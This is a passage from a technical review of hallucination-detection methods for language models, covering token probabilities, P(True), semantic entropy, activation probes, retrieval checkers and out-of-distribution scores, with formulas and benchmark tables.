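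Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, therefore scored only the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Using the lowest token score in the exact answer instead of the lowest in the whole response raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75. But on Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.53. The method also requires another model to find the answer within the response.

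Some published scores for perplexity are too high because of how researchers graded the answers. Researchers often use ROUGE-L to measure word overlap with a reference answer, and mark anything below 0.3 as wrong. If the reference is "Portugal" and the model answers "Fado is the national music of Portugal", only one of seven words matches, so the answer scores 0.25 and counts as a hallucination even though it is correct. This grading makes a detector that only flags long answers appear to work.

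*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) regraded such tests using a language model as judge, which agreed with human graders much better than word overlap did. With this change, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for a Mistral model answering real Google queries, but barely changed for a Llama model on the same questions, going from 0.709 to 0.700. The paper also found that answer length alone could rival much more complex detectors.

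### Asking the model whether its answer is true

One method is to show the model its own answer in a second prompt and ask whether it is true or false. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that P(True) worked better in larger ones. It also improved when the prompt included several other answers the model had given to the same question. Adding examples of correctly judged answers to the prompt mainly helped calibration and did less for AUROC.

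P(True) requires one extra query, and the model must also generate the extra answers if the prompt includes them. Its weakness is that the same network produces and judges the answer, and Kadavath and colleagues note that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. In Orgad and colleagues' tests with Mistral-7B-Instruct, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.66 on trivia and 0.45 on Winobias, which is worse than guessing.

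### Semantic entropy

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which a detector that compares repeated answers would flag. The simplest comparisons count words. One module of *SelfCheck-Eval* estimates how common each word of a response is among all the model's answers to the same prompt. It adds one to each distinct word's count. If the answers contain 200 words, 50 of them distinct, the total becomes 250, so a surname that appears once gets a probability of 2/250, or 0.008, and one that appears ten times gets 11/250, or 0.044. However, an unusual word isn't necessarily false, and two answers can mean the same thing in different words.

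*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) compares the meanings of a model's answers to the same question. The model first answers the question ten times, choosing randomly among likely tokens so that the answers can differ.

A program then sorts the answers into clusters, grouping two answers together if each entails the other, given the question. For the question "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. Another language model, GPT-3.5 in the main tests, judges entailment. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster, so ten answers need between 9 comparisons, if they all mean the same thing, and 45, if they all differ in meaning. Each comparison checks entailment in both directions.

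Finally, the program adds up the probabilities of the answers $s$ in each cluster $C_i$, rescales the totals so that they sum to one, and computes their entropy:

$$P(C_i\mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s\in C_i}P(s\mid x)}{\sum_j\sum_{s\in C_j}P(s\mid x)}, \qquad \text{SE}(x) \approx -\sum_i P(C_i\mid x)\log P(C_i\mid x)$$

Here $P(s\mid x)$ comes from the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so that long answers don't count for less. For providers that hide token probabilities, a discrete version uses each cluster's share of the answers as $P(C_i\mid x)$, and it performed about as well.

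Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia. Seven answers name Sydney, two name Canberra and one names Melbourne. The discrete version gives

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different cities would give $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. If all ten answers name Sydney, the semantic entropy is zero and the detector passes the answer, although the capital is Canberra. It gives zero even if the ten answers use ten different wordings. An entropy computed over the wordings would be 2.30 nats and would flag the answer, but it would also flag ten wordings of "Canberra".

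The researchers tested six open models on five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google queries and school mathematics. They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors with them. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was right. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
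|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with sampled answers and graded examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's final activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's score was also steady, at 0.78 to 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller for more capable models.

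Longer texts take far more computation to check. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people with little online coverage, and the researchers extracted 150 claims from them, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times, which added 2,700 answers in total. Discrete semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) on these claims. But once the system rejected the most suspicious 20% of claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True).

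Clustering can also cause false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Neither answer was wrong, but the program put them in separate clusters because the year doesn't entail the exact date.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Their definition excludes misconceptions learned from training text, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

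They nevertheless counted every wrong answer in their tests, whatever its cause. They argue that confabulations must be one of the main kinds of error, because the trained classifier could in theory catch other kinds too, yet it did worse than semantic entropy. That argument depends on the classifier being good, but it was a simple model trained on 400 questions per dataset, and better classifiers have since beaten semantic entropy.

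### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. To build one, researchers ask the model questions with known answers and mark each response right or wrong. They record the vector of activations $h$ at one layer and one token, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The probe costs almost nothing to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. The expense lies in the labels, and outsiders can't build probes for a model whose owner keeps its activations private.

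The choice of token matters as much for probes as for probabilities. Orgad and colleagues obtained these AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Position of the probe | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe in the first row uses activations from before the model has written anything. Like an OOD detector, it scores only the input, but it was trained on whether answers were right or wrong instead of whether questions were familiar.

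Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, extended probes to long answers. They had models write detailed responses containing many names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model, then used web search to mark each of these entities as supported or not. The probe scores every token as the model produces it, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Only part of an entity may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so the probe is trained to give a high score to at least one token of each false entity.

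On Llama-3.3-70B, this linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding small trainable components to the model's layers raised the AUROC to 0.90. These results are strong, but the labels are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. The researchers also counted entities with "insufficient information" as hallucinated, so the probe partly learned to flag claims that are hard to verify.

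More complex probes may add little over linear ones. According to *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the activations for hallucinated and correct text differ mainly in their averages. A linear probe can detect that difference, and a well-tuned one outperformed more complex designs.

### Errors that every sample repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors catch errors like the ten Sydneys. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more. If the most likely answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They measured the detectors' AUROC separately for self-consistent errors and other errors, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, one of trivia questions and one of science questions. The ranges cover all eight combinations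 of model and dataset.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe plus a second model's activations | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Semantic entropy performs much worse on self-consistent errors because they have near-zero entropy by definition, while some right answers vary and have higher entropy. The large drops for token probability and P(True) are more informative, since neither measure is used to define these errors. Probes did best but still lost accuracy, so self-consistent errors resemble right answers in the activations too.

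The last row uses a second model that reads the first model's answer. Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Part of the gain comes from using a stronger second model. When a 72-billion-parameter model checked a 7-billion-parameter one on science questions, the best combination did not use the smaller model's activations. A user with access to the larger model could ask it the question instead. But a second model with only 3 billion parameters also helped, raising the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845.

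### Probes on new datasets

A probe learns from labelled answers to particular questions, so it has its own training distribution. A legal question can be in-distribution for a language model trained on much of the web but out-of-distribution for a probe trained on trivia.

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten datasets and tested each probe on the other datasets. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but using the lowest token score in the exact answer, which requires no training, usually worked about as well. Probes transferred best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers also flipped any AUROC below 0.5, so 0.4 became 0.6, in case the signal was reversed on the new dataset. This was generous, because anyone using the probe would need labelled answers from the new dataset to know whether the signal was reversed.

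Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found an even sharper drop. Their probes, which use small sets of individual neurons in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on other subjects. However, they counted any wrong benchmark answer as a hallucination. Their six datasets also differ in both task and subject, so the drop can't be attributed to subject alone. The tasks include answering trivia questions, classifying the sentiment of financial news, and identifying vulnerable code.

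Transfer among question-answering datasets can be much better. *TriLens* (2026) computes the next-token prediction that each layer's activations would give and trains a probe on the entropy of these predictions. It compares this probe with two earlier ones, SAPLMA and ICR Probe, on four benchmarks.

| Probe | AUROC on the same dataset | AUROC on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| *TriLens* | 0.907 | 0.848 |
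| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | 0.783 | 0.563 |

The first three rows come from the same benchmarks and can be compared directly with each other, but not with the last row. TriLens is the best evidence that probes can work on unfamiliar datasets, because none of its twelve transfers fell below 0.79.

Other results are less encouraging. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes for Qwen3 models on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third, where they performed poorly unless the third was TriviaQA. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), which used Gemma 3 4B, a probe trained on life-science questions scored 0.969 on those questions but only 0.626 and 0.646 on two other datasets. A probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on the life-science questions. The probe with the best score on its own dataset transferred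 worst, possibly because it had learned peculiarities of that dataset.

A detector's accuracy also depends on where the text comes from. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports that a direction in activation space had an AUROC of 0.943 on prepared pairs of correct and hallucinated text. On text the model had generated itself, the same direction had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than guessing. A probe trained only on prepared examples may therefore be useless in a working chatbot.

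A probe that ranks answers well on new tasks may still need a new threshold. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. Predictions from models trained on trivia also helped separate questions the models could answer from ones they couldn't in arithmetic, programming and story completion, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated on these tasks. A system set to abstain when P(IK) is below 50% might therefore abstain far too often or hardly ever.

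### Checking answers against sources

Retrieval-based checkers compare an answer with outside documents. SAFE and FActScore use a language model to split a text into separate claims, search for evidence on each one, and judge whether the evidence supports it. Obeso and colleagues point out that a single sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and model queries. At three searches per claim, a paragraph with 30 claims would take 90 searches to check. That may be acceptable for a legal brief but is too slow for monitoring a chatbot as it writes.

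Retrieval doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Ten identical answers that Australia's capital is Sydney pass a semantic entropy test, but any encyclopedia contradicts them. However, Alansari and Luqman describe retrieval-based detectors as extremely sensitive to the quality of their sources. A checker that searches the open web may find the same myth that the model learned there, and it may find nothing about a little-known person's birthday. If the checker treats missing evidence as a sign of falsehood, its false alarms will mostly involve obscure facts, the same unfamiliar inputs on which models often have to guess.

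Checkers also make mistakes when good sources exist. To test their labels, Obeso and colleagues paraphrased Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 factual errors. Claude with web search found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. In a text with 10 false entities and 90 true ones, a checker with those rates would flag about 8 of the false ones and 14 of the true ones, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

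A detector doesn't need to search for a source when the user supplies one, as in summarising a document. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains probes on the activations of a separate "observer" model to detect statements that the source doesn't support. It trains the probes on the RAGTruth dataset and tests them on another, HaluEval. Depending on the observer, their AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, although RAGTruth also contains summaries.

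### What the scores reflect about the training data

Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour detectors use stored features of the training images. None of these hallucination detectors uses stored features of a language model's training text, which is rarely available in full. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapt OOD scores to language models in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*. They warn that a small sample of the training text could be misleading because it can't represent such varied material.

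Token probabilities depend on the training text only indirectly, because they also depend on how an answer is worded. Semantic entropy removes most of the effect of wording, but high entropy doesn't show whether the question was unusual or the facts were missing. A probe's labelled examples cover only the questions its designers chose. A retrieval system's library may include documents published after the model's training ended and lack others that the model was trained on.

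Kadavath and colleagues came closest to testing whether a score reflects what a particular model has learned. Because a P(IK) predictor might only measure how hard a question is for any model, they compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question. Adding a document doesn't change how common the subject was in the training text, so the score responds to whether the model can answer, not only to familiarity.

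## Why the two tasks are confused, and tests of one tool on the other

Some researchers treat hallucination detection as a form of OOD detection, for sensible reasons. Liu and colleagues, at Qualcomm AI Research and the University of California, Santa Barbara, note that a classifier given an image of an unknown class labels it anyway, which they describe as "effectively generating a 'hallucination' of the classifier". A cat-dog classifier that labels an airplane "dog" looks a lot like a chatbot that invents a birthday.

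Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, add that out-of-distribution and hallucination detectors both exist to catch untrustworthy outputs, and that designers of either can assume little about the inputs a deployed model will receive. If the tasks are that similar, language model researchers can borrow from a large body of work on image classifiers.

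The analogy is imperfect, though, because a language model can still answer an unusual question correctly. Its vocabulary contains the tokens for any answer, whereas a classifier has no label for an unknown class and so always gets it wrong.

### Shared formulas and a shared word

The two fields use many of the same scores. Perplexity is closely related to the maximum softmax probability. Mahalanobis distance was applied to images first and later to text. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) averages a model's activations over the tokens of an answer and measures how far the average is from the centre of the training examples. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the same distance alongside SAPLMA, a probe for true and false statements. A reader of that list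 could easily assume that the distance and the probe measure the same thing.

The meaning of a distance depends on which examples it is measured from. *LPDS* (2026), a study of how robustly language models solve variants of a problem, measures distance from 200 variants that the model answered correctly. A large distance means that a variant differs from those the model got right, not necessarily that it differs from the training data.

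Papers in both fields also report AUROC, and a value of 0.8 looks the same whether a score separates news articles from chat messages or right answers from wrong ones.

The word "uncertainty" adds to the confusion. Liu and colleagues write that both tasks are fundamentally about measuring a model's uncertainty. But *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) points out that uncertainty has no generally accepted formal definition in language generation. Researchers use the word for an even spread of probability over tokens, for disagreement among sampled answers and for distance from the training features. A classifier that labels an airplane "dog" with 99% probability is almost certain in the first sense but very uncertain in the last. So a model can be uncertain about OOD inputs in one sense and about its hallucinations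 in another, unrelated sense.

### Distance scores for summaries and translations

The best early evidence for the link comes from Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC news articles with short summaries. When they gave it articles from CNN, it sometimes returned "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. An OOD detector ought to prevent this kind of failure.

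Their detector averages the model's final-layer activations over the input, or over the output, and computes a relative Mahalanobis distance. It measures the distance to BBC examples and subtracts the distance to a broad sample of web pages, so that text scores high only if it is less like BBC news than like the web in general. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the activations for BBC articles from those for web pages. These are the AUROCs for separating other datasets from BBC articles:

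| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 other news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Energy, averaged over tokens | 0.460 | 0.592 | 0.960 | 0.981 |
| Mahalanobis, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
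| Trained classifier, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The distance scores worked very well as OOD detectors. Perplexity and energy, which are computed from the logits, detected chat dialogues but did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles. By these measures, the model was slightly more confident on those articles than on BBC articles, the kind it was trained on.

Ren and colleagues then asked whether the scores could predict bad outputs. They paid people to rate 400 summaries from 1 to 5, with 100 from each of four datasets (BBC, CNN/Daily Mail, Reddit and chat). They compared scores with ratings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A positive value below means that a score correctly predicted higher quality.

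| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Trained classifier, input | −0.022 | 0.233 |
| Perplexity combined with output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The right-hand column supports the people who defend the link. With all the datasets mixed together, distance predicted quality better than perplexity, and combining the two worked better still. To combine them, the researchers ranked the examples by each score, converted the ranks to percentiles and added the two percentiles. A system that withheld the outputs with the highest totals dropped the Reddit and chat summaries first, and these had the worst ratings. It left the two news datasets intact until it had withheld about 30% of all outputs.

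The middle column shows that, among BBC articles, the input's distance had essentially no relation to the quality of the summary. Both results can hold at once because the distance indicates which dataset an input comes from, and the datasets differ in average quality. Suppose people rate four news summaries above four chat summaries, and the news articles all have smaller distances than the chats. Within each group, distance and rating are unrelated. Of the 28 possible pairs, distance correctly orders all 16 with one news article and one chat, and half of the other 12, so $\tau$ is $(22 - 6)/28$, or 0.57. But the distance doesn't help in choosing between two news summaries.

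The trained classifier was the best detector of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with a near-perfect AUROC, but it predicted quality over all four datasets worse than any other score in the table. Ren and colleagues note that the classifier gave near and far OOD articles about the same score, whereas relative distance scored other news between the BBC articles and the chats.

There is better evidence that the output's distance detects errors. Its $\tau$ was 0.314 among chat summaries alone and 0.214 among Reddit summaries. Both values are above the 0.13 or so that could be due to chance with 100 ratings per dataset. Ren and colleagues suggest that repetitive or irrelevant summaries look very different from the summaries in the training data. But the raters judged informativeness, faithfulness and fluency together, so the study can't show whether the distance detects a fluent summary that is false.

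The translation experiments also show that unusual inputs are not always translated badly. The group trained an English-French model on a standard collection of news and other text, and measured quality with BLEURT, an automatic score between 0 and 1. Held-out sentences from the training collection averaged 0.674. Verses from the Koran averaged 0.491, and the input-distance detector separated them from the held-out sentences with an AUROC of 0.957. But news sentences from 2014 averaged 0.731, better than the held-out ones, and the detector still flagged them with an AUROC of 0.798. (On BLEU, an older measure of word overlap, they were slightly behind.) Legal texts, which the researchers had included as an OOD set, had the best translations, at 0.781. The detector's AUROC on them was only 0.389, so it tended to rate them as more ordinary than the held-out sentences. Their vocabulary overlapped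 heavily with the training data.

Ren and colleagues interpret perplexity as a measure of noise and ambiguity, and distance as a measure of missing training data. If that is right, the two scores combine well because they measure different things. This is a good reason to run both, but it hardly justifies treating the tasks as one.

### From typical text to typical right answers

Later work mostly failed to repeat this success on general-purpose language models. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025), Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tested distance scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects the most suspicious ones, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection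 scores 1. For example, if the average quality over all rejection rates is 0.60 with random rejection, 0.90 with perfect rejection and 0.75 with a detector, the detector's ratio is 0.5.

Distances computed from whole answers had ratios close to or below zero on most of the datasets. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but even there the distances did no better than the probability of the answer.

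Vazhentsev and colleagues made the distances useful with two changes. They computed a distance for each token and averaged the results, and they built the reference only from tokens in answers that were correct or of good quality. On medical questions and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, filtering the reference raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3. They chose this reference because the training text is rarely available and a model may do badly on parts of it anyway. With the filter, the score measures how unlike known right answers an answer is, rather than how unusual it is compared with the training data, which brings the score close to a probe.

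The full method goes further in that direction. It collects distances from every layer and trains a linear regression to predict answer quality from them together with the answer's probability. These are some of the prediction rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Test questions | Answer probability alone | With distances, trained on the same dataset | With distances, trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
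| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.122 |
| Medical questions | 0.356 | 0.575 | 0.304 |
| Science questions | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.598 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exams | 0.405 | 0.816 | 0.681 |

The gains on MMLU are large and remain when the method is trained on different data. On TruthfulQA and the medical questions, the version trained on different data did worse than the plain answer probability. A second version, which combines the two scores by a tuned rule, did better and had the best average rank in this test. The method added only 5 to 8% to running time, whereas methods that sample several answers added at least 315%.

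Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 scores on four hallucination tasks and three models. Plain and relative Mahalanobis distance were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 task-model combinations. The group tentatively suggests that because a hallucinated answer comes from the same model as a correct one, its activations needn't be unusual. They also say the choice of layer and reference data may have affected the results.

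They fitted each distance to 1,000 examples from the same dataset as the test questions, so the test inputs were ordinary relative to the reference. The distances failed to find errors among these inputs, as they had for BBC articles. This test provides little evidence about what distance adds when inputs do shift. The models were also old and small (Llama 2 7B and 13B, and a 7B Mistral), so the ranking could differ for current ones.

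### Closeness to a token and distance to a boundary

Liu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to detect hallucinations with OOD detectors, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They wanted a detector that needs no training and only one answer from the model. Comparing several answers is awkward for reasoning problems because two correct solutions can use very different steps.

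The last layer has a weight vector $w_c$ for each token $c$, and $\hat c$ is the token with the highest logit. Both scores come from earlier OOD detectors for images and use the feature vector $h$ and an estimate $\mu$ of the average feature vector in training.

The first score, NCI, measures how closely the features point towards the weights of the top token:

$$s_{\text{NCI}}(h) = \frac{w_{\hat c}\cdot(h-\mu)}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}$$

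The other, fDBD, measures how far the features would have to move before a different token became the top choice. For an alternative token $c$, that distance is the gap between the two logits divided by the distance between the two weight vectors. The score averages this over $k$ alternatives and divides by the length of $h-\mu$:

$$s_{\text{fDBD}}(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c}\frac{u_{\hat c}-u_c}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert\,\lVert h-\mu\rVert}$$

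Low values of either score count as signs of hallucination. Suppose the weights for "bank" are (1, 1) and those for "library" are (1, 0), and take $\mu$ as zero. Features of (3, 4) give logits of 7 and 3. The feature vector has length 5, so NCI is 7/5, or 1.4. The logits differ by 4 and the weight vectors are 1 apart, so fDBD is 4/5, or 0.8. Features of (4.8, 1.4) also have length 5 but give logits of 6.2 and 4.8. NCI falls to 1.24, and fDBD falls to 0.28 because "library" is now a close second.

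Liu and colleagues had to make three adaptations. First, they couldn't compute $\mu$ without the training text, so they replaced it with the point where the logits of all tokens are as nearly equal as possible, which depends only on the last layer's weights and biases. On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, NCI's AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was 0.661 with this replacement. With an average computed from CSQA's training questions, it was 0.628, slightly below perplexity's 0.632.

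Most tokens in the vocabulary are never serious alternatives, so the researchers also adapted fDBD to average only over the $k$ tokens with the next-highest logits. The choice of $k$ hardly mattered on CSQA. The best value, $k=1000$, gave an AUROC of 0.692, compared with 0.686 for a single alternative and 0.682 for all of them.

The last adaptation concerns random sampling. Both scores refer to the most likely output, which a classifier always chooses, but a language model may sample a less likely token. Liu and colleagues average the scores over all the tokens of an answer. They expect any mismatch to be brief, because an unlikely token tends to lead the model into steps where it is less certain. At four sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, average AUROCs on CSQA stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 for NCI and between 0.68 and 0.69 for fDBD.

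The main tests added two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the multiple-choice set AQuA. The AUROCs below measure how well each method separates right final answers from wrong ones. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions among several answers, and semantic entropy each used three samples.

| Model and score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
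| Llama-3.2-3B: semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: SelfCheckGPT | 0.642 | 0.743 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: fDBD, chosen $k$ | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: perplexity | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: P(True) | 0.680 | 0.703 | 0.729 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: SelfCheckGPT | 0.602 | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B: NCI | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
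| Qwen-2.5-7B: fDBD, chosen $k$ | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

The new scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, and fDBD beat every baseline in all six comparisons. It also beat three probability baselines on the larger Qwen-3-32B, where its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.806, compared with 0.769 for perplexity. Neither score added more than 1 millisecond to the small Llama model's 32 milliseconds per token. On TruthfulQA, where answers are open-ended, NCI had an AUROC of 0.682, compared with 0.638 for perplexity.

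Some of the margins are less certain than they look. AQuA's test set has only 254 questions, so an AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.03 even if half the answers are wrong. (The paper gives CSQA's size as both 1,319 and 1,221 questions. The second is probably correct, since 1,319 is the size of GSM8K.) The maximum softmax probability baseline had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on GSM8K for Qwen-2.5-7B and on CSQA for three Qwen3 models. This suggests that nearly all the answers had tied scores, perhaps because of the same kind of rounding that Jaeger and colleagues found in image classifiers.

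Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long. An average over such a short answer includes far fewer steps at which uncertainty can show than an average over a long chain of reasoning.

### Common cause or common measure

These experiments show that two scores from the OOD literature can help find wrong answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that treating hallucination detection as OOD detection is a promising route to safety. But they labelled the answers as right or wrong without labelling the questions as in- or out-of-distribution. The results would look the same if every question in the three datasets were in-distribution for the models.

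The success has two possible explanations. Unusual inputs might cause both low scores and wrong answers, in which case the tasks would share a cause. Or the scores might measure label uncertainty, which can accompany an error whether or not the input is unusual, and the tasks would share only a method of measurement.

The formulas favour the second explanation. The last layer of Llama-3.2-3B has no bias terms, so the stand-in for the training mean is simply the origin, a vector of zeros. With $\mu=0$ and no biases, NCI reduces to

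$$s_{\text{NCI}}(h) = \frac{u_{\hat c}}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

which is the maximum logit divided by the length of the feature vector. In the same way, fDBD becomes an average logit gap, rescaled by the lengths of some vectors. Neither formula contains any record of what the training inputs were like, beyond what the network's weights retain, and the same is true of plain softmax. The one version that did use an average over real examples was worse, though it used CSQA questions as the sample, and those may represent Llama's training text poorly.

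Varying $k$ also showed that comparing the top token with one other token worked almost as well as comparing it with a thousand. Nearly all the useful information therefore lay in how close the second choice came to the first, which is the simplest form of label uncertainty. Liu and colleagues describe the method in a summary for lay readers as tracking uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions.

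Both scores also leave out the magnitude of the features, which OOD detectors for images often use. If the features in the example double from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the logits double to 14 and 6, but NCI stays at 1.4 and fDBD at 0.8. An input whose features lie far outside the training range, in a direction that clearly favours one token, therefore scores as safe. Mahalanobis distance would flag this input because it measures how far the features are from the training data. fDBD measures distance from the nearest rival token, so it treats a large distance as a sign of safety.

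Label uncertainty can fairly be defended as an OOD score for images, because such a score doesn't have to measure unusualness directly and label uncertainty often rises on unusual images. Kang and colleagues' finding that predictions drift towards a constant suggests why. The same defence needs separate evidence for text, and Ren and colleagues' results on news articles count against it, because their model was no less confident on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC ones.

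### Combining detectors under one false-alarm limit

Li and colleagues borrow a statistical procedure from OOD detection instead of a score. Hallucination detectors may disagree about an answer, and flagging it whenever any detector raises an alarm would produce too many false alarms. Their method limits the total number of false alarms.

It starts with a calibration set $\mathcal C$ of prompts that the model answers correctly. For a new prompt, each detector $j$ gives a score $t_j$, with high values suspicious. The method converts the score into a conformal p-value, roughly the share of calibration prompts that look at least as suspicious:

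$$q_j = \frac{1+\#\{\text{calibration scores of detector } j \text{ that are at least } t_j\}}{1+|\mathcal C|}$$

It then sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and flags the prompt if, for any position $j$ in the sorted list,

$$q_{(j)} \le \frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{K} 1/i}\cdot\frac{j}{K}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate and $\epsilon$ a small safety margin. With four detectors, $\alpha=0.1$ and the margin left out, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. One very suspicious score, with a p-value of 0.010, is enough to flag a prompt. So are three moderately suspicious ones at 0.030, 0.033 and 0.035, since the third is below 0.036, although none of them would pass the first limit alone.

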